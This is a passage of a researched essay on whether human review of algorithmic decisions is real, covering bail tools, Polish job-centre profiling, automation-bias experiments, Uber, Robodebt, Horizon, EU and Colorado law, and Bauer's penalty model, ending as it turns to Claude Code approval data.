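The legislature was trying to reduce a growing jail population, and it set a cut-off of 14 points, which about 90% of cases fell below. Judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases, which a cut-off of 4 points would have matched. The tool itself didn't change in June 2011, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

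She analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But high-risk defendants are a poor comparison for most other defendants, so she also compared cases on either side of the cut-off, because defendants with 13 and 14 points are much alike but only those with 13 came with a recommendation.

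| | Extra lenient bail just below the high-risk cut-off |
|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 6.5 percentage points |
| After the recommendation | 12.7 percentage points |
| Difference | 6.2 percentage points |

Judges had already been more lenient just below the cut-off, partly because they heard "moderate" instead of "high". Subtracting the earlier gap does not completely remove that effect. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time.

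Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Just above the cut-off, 16% of defendants received lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40% for marginal cases.

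Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame with the legislature if the person they release is arrested again. Such a release looks like a mistake, whereas nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Her best evidence comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed a tool to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

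This makes it unlikely that judges were only learning from the prediction, but it doesn't prove they were thinking about blame. Some may just have felt they should follow the new law. The duty to give a reason was also introduced at the same time as the recommendation, so the study can't separate their effects, though giving a reason such as "flight risk" takes very little effort.

### The judges drift back

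A 15-point rise from 31% takes lenient bail to about 46%, so judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended against it.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied the same law over a longer period, using more than a million Kentucky cases. Bail decisions changed considerably at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with the releases.

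In Kentucky, reviewers accepted the recommendation less and less, which is the opposite of the usual worry that they will end up accepting everything. The presumption eroded, which may have been bad for defendants whom the law meant to release, but humans did not lose control.

Liability could explain the drift as well as the initial jump. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but never about jailed ones who wouldn't have, so experience pushes judges only toward detention. Voters may also blame the legislature less readily than Albright's model assumes. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* links judges' disregard for the recommendations to the political pressures of getting and keeping their jobs. Kentucky stopped using this version of the risk tool in mid-2013, so some of the later drift may have had other causes.

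Kentucky got a much larger change when it released eligible low-level defendants automatically instead of relying on judges to agree. A separate study, Albright (2025), found that under this Administrative Release programme, release without money bail or a promise to pay more than tripled, rising by 50 percentage points. These defendants had less serious cases than many of those covered by the 2011 recommendation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

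### Poland records every disagreement

Polish job centres made disagreeing with the software much more awkward. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, it put 2% of them in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Most people in the third profile, who were supposedly the furthest from getting a job, were offered no help.

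The software took eight facts, such as age and education, from existing records. A counsellor then asked 16 more questions and selected the answers from fixed lists. To change the resulting profile, she had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. She also saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change.

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so they knew they could. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think counsellors were reluctant partly because they had to justify changes in writing, which took time and exposed them to ministerial control.

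Counsellors were certainly short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. If a justification took two minutes to write, disagreeing would have made the average interview nearly 40% longer.

The 0.58% figure understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, because they also chose the answers that went into the software. One question was what made it hard for the person to find work. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought the lack of an address put employers off. Others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

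A counsellor who disagreed with the software could therefore avoid writing a justification by entering different answers. This was harder to check than an open override. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the list of answers, so an unemployed person couldn't see that hers had been changed, and she had no right to appeal against her profile. The written reason was meant to make disagreement accountable, but some disagreement took the form of changed answers, which nobody recorded.

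Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations about half the time when they only had to say a few words. Poland's counsellors had to write a justification, and did so in one case out of 170. Having to write can't explain the whole difference, because judges are independent officials with their own reasons to be strict, while the counsellors were employees with a long queue. *How Context Matters*, a study of how the Polish staff oversaw the software, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected what they did. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on individual reviewers' mental limitations.

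### Prisoners and migrants

In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will be violent or reoffend, and the ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reported in 2021 that staff departed from the system's rating in 3.2% of cases. That is more than five times the Polish rate, but the two systems differ too much for this to show that Catalan staff were more careful. Catalan staff also supply many of the answers that RisCanvi uses, so they too can disagree without recording an override.

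A UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases recommends people for immigration enforcement action. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The Home Office says that a person considers every recommendation. That may be true, but the form does not record how carefully officials considered the recommendations they accepted.

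A form that requires reasons only for disagreeing with the tool also leaves an uneven record. If a migrant challenges a decision, the file may contain a full explanation for each time an official disagreed with the tool and nothing for the times she agreed, which is when a mistake by the tool would have gone through.

### What if both answers take one click?

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives some idea of what reviewers do when disagreeing with the machine is no harder than agreeing. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

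The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a task. For the hiring version, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending version, they received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had done.

The researchers randomly gave them one of three kinds of support.

| Support | Professionals | What the AI used |
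|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Nothing |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Age, education, income and interview score |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | The same, plus gender and nationality |

The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as the other group followed the fair AI.

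Neither group followed the AI's advice very closely. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and those who received it earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on software, rather than automation bias.

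But the advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Reviewers can therefore reject many recommendations and still pass on the machine's bias, depending on which ones they reject. In its summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

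The low rate of agreement may not carry over to a real bank, because the participants had no manager, no queue and no explanation to write, and only a few euros were at stake. Follow-up interviews suggested that they would behave differently at work, since they put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

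### Automation bias under controlled conditions

Other experiments have found people following bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the chatbot.

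The researchers assigned the doctors at random, so we can attribute the lower scores to the planted errors. The trial doesn't show that doctors would do better without a chatbot, because both groups had one. It was also small, and half of the cases in the affected group contained errors, more than a doctor would expect from a good system.

Automation bias doesn't appear in every experiment. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert giving the same advice. In one, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned. Civil servants in a later experiment were not, possibly because a recent scandal over the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them more alert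 to discrimination.

How much people rely on a machine seems to depend on the task, how convincing the advice looks and what they have heard about such systems. Rules that treat reliance as a flaw in the reviewer's thinking can miss these influences. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the EU AI Act's explicit mention of automation bias. Making reviewers aware of the bias can't do much harm, but the professionals in the Commission's experiment were clearly warned about the generic AI and still followed its advice as often as the fair AI's.

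### Are most overrides mistakes?

A form that discourages overrides may be a good thing if overrides usually make decisions worse. The strongest evidence that they do comes from bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges there did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

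A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends may have different priorities without being worse at predicting. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, it estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release.

That is hard to answer because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of those released by lenient judges therefore gives an idea of what those jailed by strict judges would have done.

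On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, so it is hard to attribute them to judges pursuing some other legitimate aim.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, so override rates alone couldn't have identified them, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on paper.

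These judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also put too much weight on things that predict little, like an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

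The study seriously challenges the assumption that more overrides mean better oversight. But it compares reviewers with a tool that predicted fairly well, on a decision whose outcome the court could later check. Polish counsellors had much less reason to trust their software, since it couldn't even record that someone was homeless. The average result for judges is also weak evidence about rare, obvious faults, such as a score based on someone else's criminal record, which almost any reviewer should override.

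### When is a written reason worth the trouble?

Discouraging all overrides equally deters good ones along with bad ones. Suppose ten judges each override the machine 100 times. On balance, nine of them add two wrong decisions each, and the tenth prevents five. These numbers are invented, except for the proportion of good judges, which Angelova and colleagues found.

| Rule | Overrides | Effect on wrong decisions |
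|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 1,000 | 13 more |
| A written reason halves every judge's overrides | 500 | 6.5 more |
| Nobody may override | 0 | No change |
| Only the tenth judge may override | 100 | 5 fewer |

If requiring a written reason halves every reviewer's overrides, it also halves the net damage they do, but overrides still do more harm than good. They can become beneficial overall only if the requirement discourages the nine in ten reviewers whose overrides make decisions worse more than the one in ten whose overrides improve them.

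Asking reviewers what they know that the machine doesn't might achieve this. A judge who has just heard that the defendant has a place in a drug treatment programme can answer in one line. But so can a judge who is worried about an out-of-state address, because the algorithm didn't consider that either. Someone would have to compare the reasons with what happened later to discover that only one was useful, and they would learn almost nothing from a reason as vague as "flight risk".

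Requiring written reasons for overrides is therefore easiest to justify where someone has compared the machine's performance with the reviewers', reads their reasons and tells them how their overrides turned out. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained about the lack of such feedback. Where nobody knows how often the machine is wrong, the requirement discourages reviewers from overriding its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

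Organisations can also choose which decision needs a reason. Kentucky required one only for the harsher decision, so a judge had to explain demanding money from a low-risk defendant but could release a high-risk one without explanation. A bank could similarly ask its officer to justify refusals but let her approve loans in one click. In the earlier example, a reason with a burden of 4 would lower her threshold for overturning a refusal from 50% to 30%. She would correct more wrong refusals but also approve some loans that she thinks the software was probably right to refuse, and the bank would lose money on some of them.

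## Who has to prove that the review was real or the machine was right?

A burden of proof works like a default, because it determines who wins when neither side has enough evidence. A dispute about an automated decision can raise three questions of proof, and what a firm records depends on who bears the burden on each.

| Question | If the burden is on the person affected or a regulator | If the burden is on the firm |
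|---|---|---|
| Did a person really review the decision? | The firm gains little by recording what its reviewers do | The firm needs records of what reviewers read, asked and changed |
| Was the machine's output correct? | The person has to find a fault in software she can't inspect | The firm needs test results, error logs and the data behind the output |
| Is the system risky enough to need oversight? | A regulator has to investigate systems already in use | The firm needs a written assessment before it starts |

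A firm can have good evidence that the review was real but none that the machine was right. For example, a bank might prove that its officer read the file carefully, even though the refusal was based on somebody else's debt.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had made these decisions, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's internal protocols required these employees to consider other facts too.

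A driver in London could not know what someone in Kraków had read. The court of first instance accepted that people had reviewed the decisions, but the appeal court later overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that drivers' groups objected in 2021 that workers had to prove they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency.

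In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (discussed in Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). In its privacy statement, Uber said it made automated decisions when deactivating users for fraud, and its messages to the drivers were too general to identify what they had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had temporarily blocked an account, talked to the driver and then decided whether to close it.

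The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. A company that reads the judgment will probably start recording its interviews. That would be better than never contacting the driver, but the record would not show whether the interviewer had already made up her mind.

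Dutch civil procedure normally requires the party making a claim to prove it, while Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor's site, raise the question of whether the ruling against Uber partly reversed the burden of proof. It seems to have done so in practice, because the privacy statement made the drivers' claim plausible and Uber then lost because it couldn't supply evidence that only Uber could have had.

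The same court gave two more judgments that day, one of them against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that the drivers in that case wanted to know about Ola's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", among other things. Across the three cases, the court treated ride allocation, pricing and fraud scoring, among other processes, as automated decisions.

The court also held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises this reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. This reading also means that a company that proves human involvement escapes both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain. If a person reviews a driver's case badly, the driver may therefore have less information with which to challenge the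 decision than if nobody had reviewed it.

Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Because the drivers had mainly asked for information, these penalties gave Uber a stronger reason to explain its decisions than to review them carefully.

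### What should a firm be able to show?

Under the ICO's draft guidance for Britain, the reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limitations, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. Someone who designed the system, or who only types in the data, doesn't count.

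A record that "a manager approved the warning" takes little effort to write and would satisfy a careless auditor. It takes longer to record that she checked the bus strike the employee mentioned, and this is hard to do without reading the file. The draft guidance doesn't specify which kind of record it requires.

The ICO estimates in its impact assessment that reading the guidance will cost each organisation about £111, and it lists record keeping among the continuing costs. That £111 would pay for about 18 of the 12-minute loan reviews costed earlier at £6 each. Reviews are the main expense, so a firm that can prove human involvement without reviewing carefully saves most of the money.

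Some firms don't realise that the question applies to them. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. An employer who thinks that its managers decide has no obvious reason to collect evidence that they do. The draft guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected a final version later in 2026.

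Firms also have less to gain from proving human involvement since Britain relaxed Article 22. Under the old rule, a decision with real human review fell outside the prohibition, which gave organisations a reason to build reviewers into the process. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that this incentive has largely gone for ordinary data. Proving meaningful involvement now mainly spares an organisation from having to offer the safeguards, such as a reviewer on request.

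The organisation still has one burden after the change. When it relies on its legitimate interests or a public task to use people's data, they can object, and it must stop unless it can demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds". Shoosmiths argues that someone has to look at the objection to make that case. However, that person may only defend the use of the software in general, without reconsidering the decision about the individual who objected.

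Shoosmiths also describes an Austrian case in which the court accepted several signs that people were really involved, including training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinising the results, keeping records, and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. These are better evidence than a signature, but an organisation could document all of them without knowing what share of the software's mistakes its advisers catch.

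### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme made people disprove a calculation that was often wrong. The welfare agency, Centrelink, based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When Centrelink's system lacked the fortnightly figures, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Averaging income over a year can produce a debt even when the tax record is right and the person's claims were honest. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her total of A$26,000, divided by 26 fortnights, is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have had undeclared earnings in all 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

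Before the automated system arrived in 2016, staff investigated such discrepancies by hand and could ask employers for records. The new system removed most of these checks and wrote to the recipient instead. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the system used the average. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At that peak, spending an hour on each case would have taken more than 500 full-time officials, so the government saved a lot by leaving the work to recipients.

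Australian law had not changed to require this. The government still had to establish that a debt existed, as Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, said in several decisions in 2017. The government didn't appeal those decisions and kept raising debts by averaging until late 2019. The legal burden of proof helped the few people who reached a tribunal, but everyone else faced the burden that Centrelink's letters imposed.

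In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had wrongly asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Human review would have helped only if the reviewers had been allowed to question the averaging, because a clerk who just checked that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved all of these debts.

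### The presumption that Horizon worked

When the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches, its evidence was often a shortfall in the accounts kept by Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A branch manager who blamed Horizon therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault in a system that other people controlled.

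English law once put this burden on the prosecution. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could admit its records. The Post Office told the Law Commission in 1995 that it would find prosecution difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions from these prosecutions between 2000 and 2015.

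In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained errors that could cause apparent shortfalls. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors for years, but the presumption gave the Post Office little reason to search it before prosecuting, because anything it found could only help the defence. As a prosecutor, the Post Office also had a duty to disclose such material, and it repeatedly failed to do so.

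Bringing back section 69 might not have prevented this. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could testify that they were reliable, even without technical expertise. If courts had accepted similar evidence about Horizon, a Post Office manager could have testified that the system normally worked, and the prosecution would have met its burden without anyone looking for errors.

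In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. Its ministers worried that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay cases involving thousands of digital documents. This is a good objection to demanding an expert for every text message, but a weaker one when a whole prosecution rests on the output of one accounting system. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby expects that reversing the presumption would help courts exclude unreliable evidence efficiently, and that insurers would step in where manufacturers fall short of the reliability courts want.

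Reform has been slow. In February 2026, JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The amendment's supporters told the House of Lords that month that the presumption was "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March, Lord Beamish, who had long campaigned for the branch managers, told the Lords he thought the government had put the matter in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament). A minister, Lord Stockwood, was more encouraging, saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). The presumption still applied at the time of the March debate.

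### New presumptions for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to prove that software was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, which covers products, expressly including software, that reach the market after that date.

An injured person still starts with the burden. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The directive then offers her several presumptions:

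- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

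The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Suppose that software in an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose. If the pump obviously malfunctioned, she doesn't have to find the faulty line of code. The manufacturer might rebut the presumption with logs showing that somebody entered the wrong weight. Without logs it would have little evidence to offer, so the presumption gives it a reason to keep them. But manufacturers only have to disclose evidence they have, so a company that suspects a problem may prefer not to run the test that would confirm it.

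The directive does little for most of the people in the earlier examples. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss from a refused loan. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so a hospital whose doctors approve every recommendation would not normally be liable under it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer to covering human reviewers. It dealt with claims based on fault. If an organisation had failed to monitor a high-risk system as the instructions required, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure caused the harmful output. That would have given employers a direct reason to supervise their software. But the proposal left out harm caused by a person who acted after receiving advice from an AI, on the ground that ordinary liability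 rules could handle it. A case might therefore have fallen outside the directive even if a loan officer had only clicked to confirm the system's recommendation.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, and nothing has replaced it (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). National rules on fault still apply, and they usually require the claimant to prove both the fault and its consequences.

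### Who decides that a system is risky?

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of software, including hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, grading students and several kinds of police and border work. A regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular hiring program is dangerous, because the use itself normally makes it high-risk.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets the provider, usually the company that develops the system, claim an exemption from the rules for high-risk systems if the system poses no significant risk. A system may qualify, for example, because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person to assess. The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system, register the system, and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. Nobody has to approve the exemption first, so it stands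 unless a regulator challenges it.

Systems that profile individuals can't use the exemption, so a program that scores loan applicants remains high-risk, while one that sorts their letters by language probably doesn't. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, don't let companies escape the rules by adding a human reviewer who can't actually overturn the output. That is stricter than the American exemption for medical decision support, which depends on whether a doctor could check the advice. But a provider still makes the first judgement about its own reviewers, usually before it has a customer who could show how those reviewers behave.

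Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

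A regulator can easily confirm that a bank has appointed and trained a reviewer, but will find it much harder to confirm that the reviewer notices mistakes. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. These clinicians were qualified and free to disagree with the AI, so a file listing their training and authority might have looked satisfactory.

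The AI Act's duties were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). For AI that is part of products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. A bank that uses a credit score must already follow the GDPR, but it won't have to prove that its reviewers meet Article 14 of the AI Act until December 2027.

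### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. If a deployer adopted a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact every year, gave the required notices and met its other duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The state attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, could then try to prove otherwise.

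This appealed to cautious companies because a list of documents is more definite than "reasonable care". It also affected their spending, since an impact assessment counted towards the presumption, whereas an extra ten minutes with each rejected applicant counted only so far as the act required human review. People could appeal against adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible, unless delay would endanger them or an appeal was otherwise against their interests.

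The act never took effect. Colorado delayed it from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the presumption that went with it. It focuses on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, correction of wrong data, and human review on request where this is commercially reasonable. A company will mainly have to show that it responded properly to people who made requests, rather than that it took care with everyone.

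Under both Colorado's old act and the EU AI Act, a firm's own documents count in its favour, but they can help it more in the EU. A provider there that claims an exemption may avoid the oversight duties altogether, whereas a company in Colorado would still have owed the duty of care, and only the burden of proof would have moved.

### Does a burden on the firm keep reviewers attentive?

In the earlier model, a careful check is worthwhile for the firm when the expected loss from a missed error exceeds the cost of checking. Putting the burden of proof on the firm raises that loss, because more of the people the firm harms will win their claims. But it also makes anything that looks like proof more valuable to the firm.

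Suppose that 2% of the applicants a bank's software rejects should have been accepted. Carefully reviewing a rejection costs £6 and catches 80% of these mistakes. One in ten applicants whose mistaken rejection goes uncorrected brings a claim worth £5,000. If the applicant has to prove that nobody reviewed her file, she wins 20% of the time, and each missed error costs the bank £100 on average. If the bank has to prove that somebody did, and has no record, she wins 80% of the time and the average cost rises to £400. Suppose also that a signed note costs 50p and brings her chance of winning back down to 20%, whether or not the officer read the file. These figures are illustrative.

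| What the bank does with each refusal | Cost when the applicant has the burden | Cost when the bank has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2.00 | £8.00 |
| Careful check, no note | £6.40 | £7.60 |
| Signed note, no careful check | £2.50 | £2.50 |
| Careful check and signed note | £6.90 | £6.90 |

When the applicant bears the burden of proof, the bank does best by doing nothing. Shifting the burden to the bank makes a careful check cheaper than doing nothing, as supporters of the shift hope. But writing the note without doing the check is cheaper still, and it leaves every wrong refusal in place.

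The result changes if the court doesn't accept a signature as proof of review. If a note helps the bank only when it mentions something specific that an officer could have learned by reading the file, an empty note is worthless. The bank's best choice is then a careful check with a proper note, at £6.90 instead of £8.00. The Amsterdam court did something similar when it asked Uber for actual cases. The old English rule on computer evidence did the opposite, at least when a store detective's word was enough.

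Even then, the bank bears the loss, not the officer who does the reading. Unless the bank gives her more time or checks her work, she may see the new burden as just another box to complete. She may also become more cautious in the wrong direction, because people respond to the mistakes they expect to be blamed for, as Albright found with Kentucky's judges. If only refusals lead to claims, an officer can protect the bank by approving doubtful applicants. Some of them would benefit, but others would get loans they can't repay.

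No study seems to have measured how often reviewers catch errors before and after a burden of proof moves. The Uber, Robodebt and Horizon cases show that organisations without the burden can leave serious errors undiscovered for years, but not how carefully the same organisations would have checked if they had carried it.

### Bauer's model of penalties

Bauer's formal model of contracts between businesses, published in September 2026, offers an argument for making firms pay more than the harm they cause. A provider says that it keeps people who can take over when its AI fails, but the client can't verify this. The provider can make the claim believable by promising to pay if a failure occurs, because a provider without capable people would find that promise too expensive.

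The size of the promise depends on how often the client can prove a failure. Write v for the client's loss and θ for the chance of proving it. The payment L makes the client whole on average only if

L ≥ v / θ

If the loss is £10,000 and the client can prove 80% of failures, the provider must promise to pay £12,500. If the client checks the work with an AI built on the same underlying model, both may make the same mistakes. If that halves the provable share to 40%, the promise must rise to £25,000. On this reasoning, a presumption in the client's favour could partly replace a larger penalty, because it raises θ, the share of failures the client can prove.

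Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts have struck down such a clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would enforce up to four times the loss if it accepted preserving human backup as a legitimate interest, and only the loss itself if it didn't. He also assumes that a court would accept that interest only where promised payments as large as businesses expect courts to enforce could distinguish good providers from bad ones.

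Under these assumptions, expectations are self-fulfilling. If businesses expect courts to enforce payments of more than about 1.77 times the loss, the expected multiple rises towards four. If they expect less, it falls to one, and at that level no promise can prove that the backup exists, because some failures always go unproved. If insurance cover disappeared for long enough, expectations could fall below the threshold, and they wouldn't recover when cover returned unless another shock raised them.

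A computer has checked the model's central deductions, so the assumptions are the part most open to doubt. Bauer based the model's numbers on legal sources and his own earlier calculations rather than estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has accepted preserving professional capability as a legitimate interest. He also discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject.

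The model fits a refused borrower badly because she doesn't negotiate a penalty clause with her bank. It covers contractual payments, not regulators' fines. In the model, a provider either maintains its human backup or abandons it, so it omits the case of a bank that keeps all its loan officers while each reads a little less every month.

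## How fast does human review thin out, and does the default set the pace?

Banks don't seem to publish figures on how carefully their loan officers review automated decisions from month to month. The closest substitute is a set of measurements from Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. It takes actions itself, such as editing files and running commands, and at first it asked the user to approve each one. Anthropic has published how often people approved, how many turned off the approval requests, and how many dangerous commands they let through in a test.

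### Leaving a default in a few seconds

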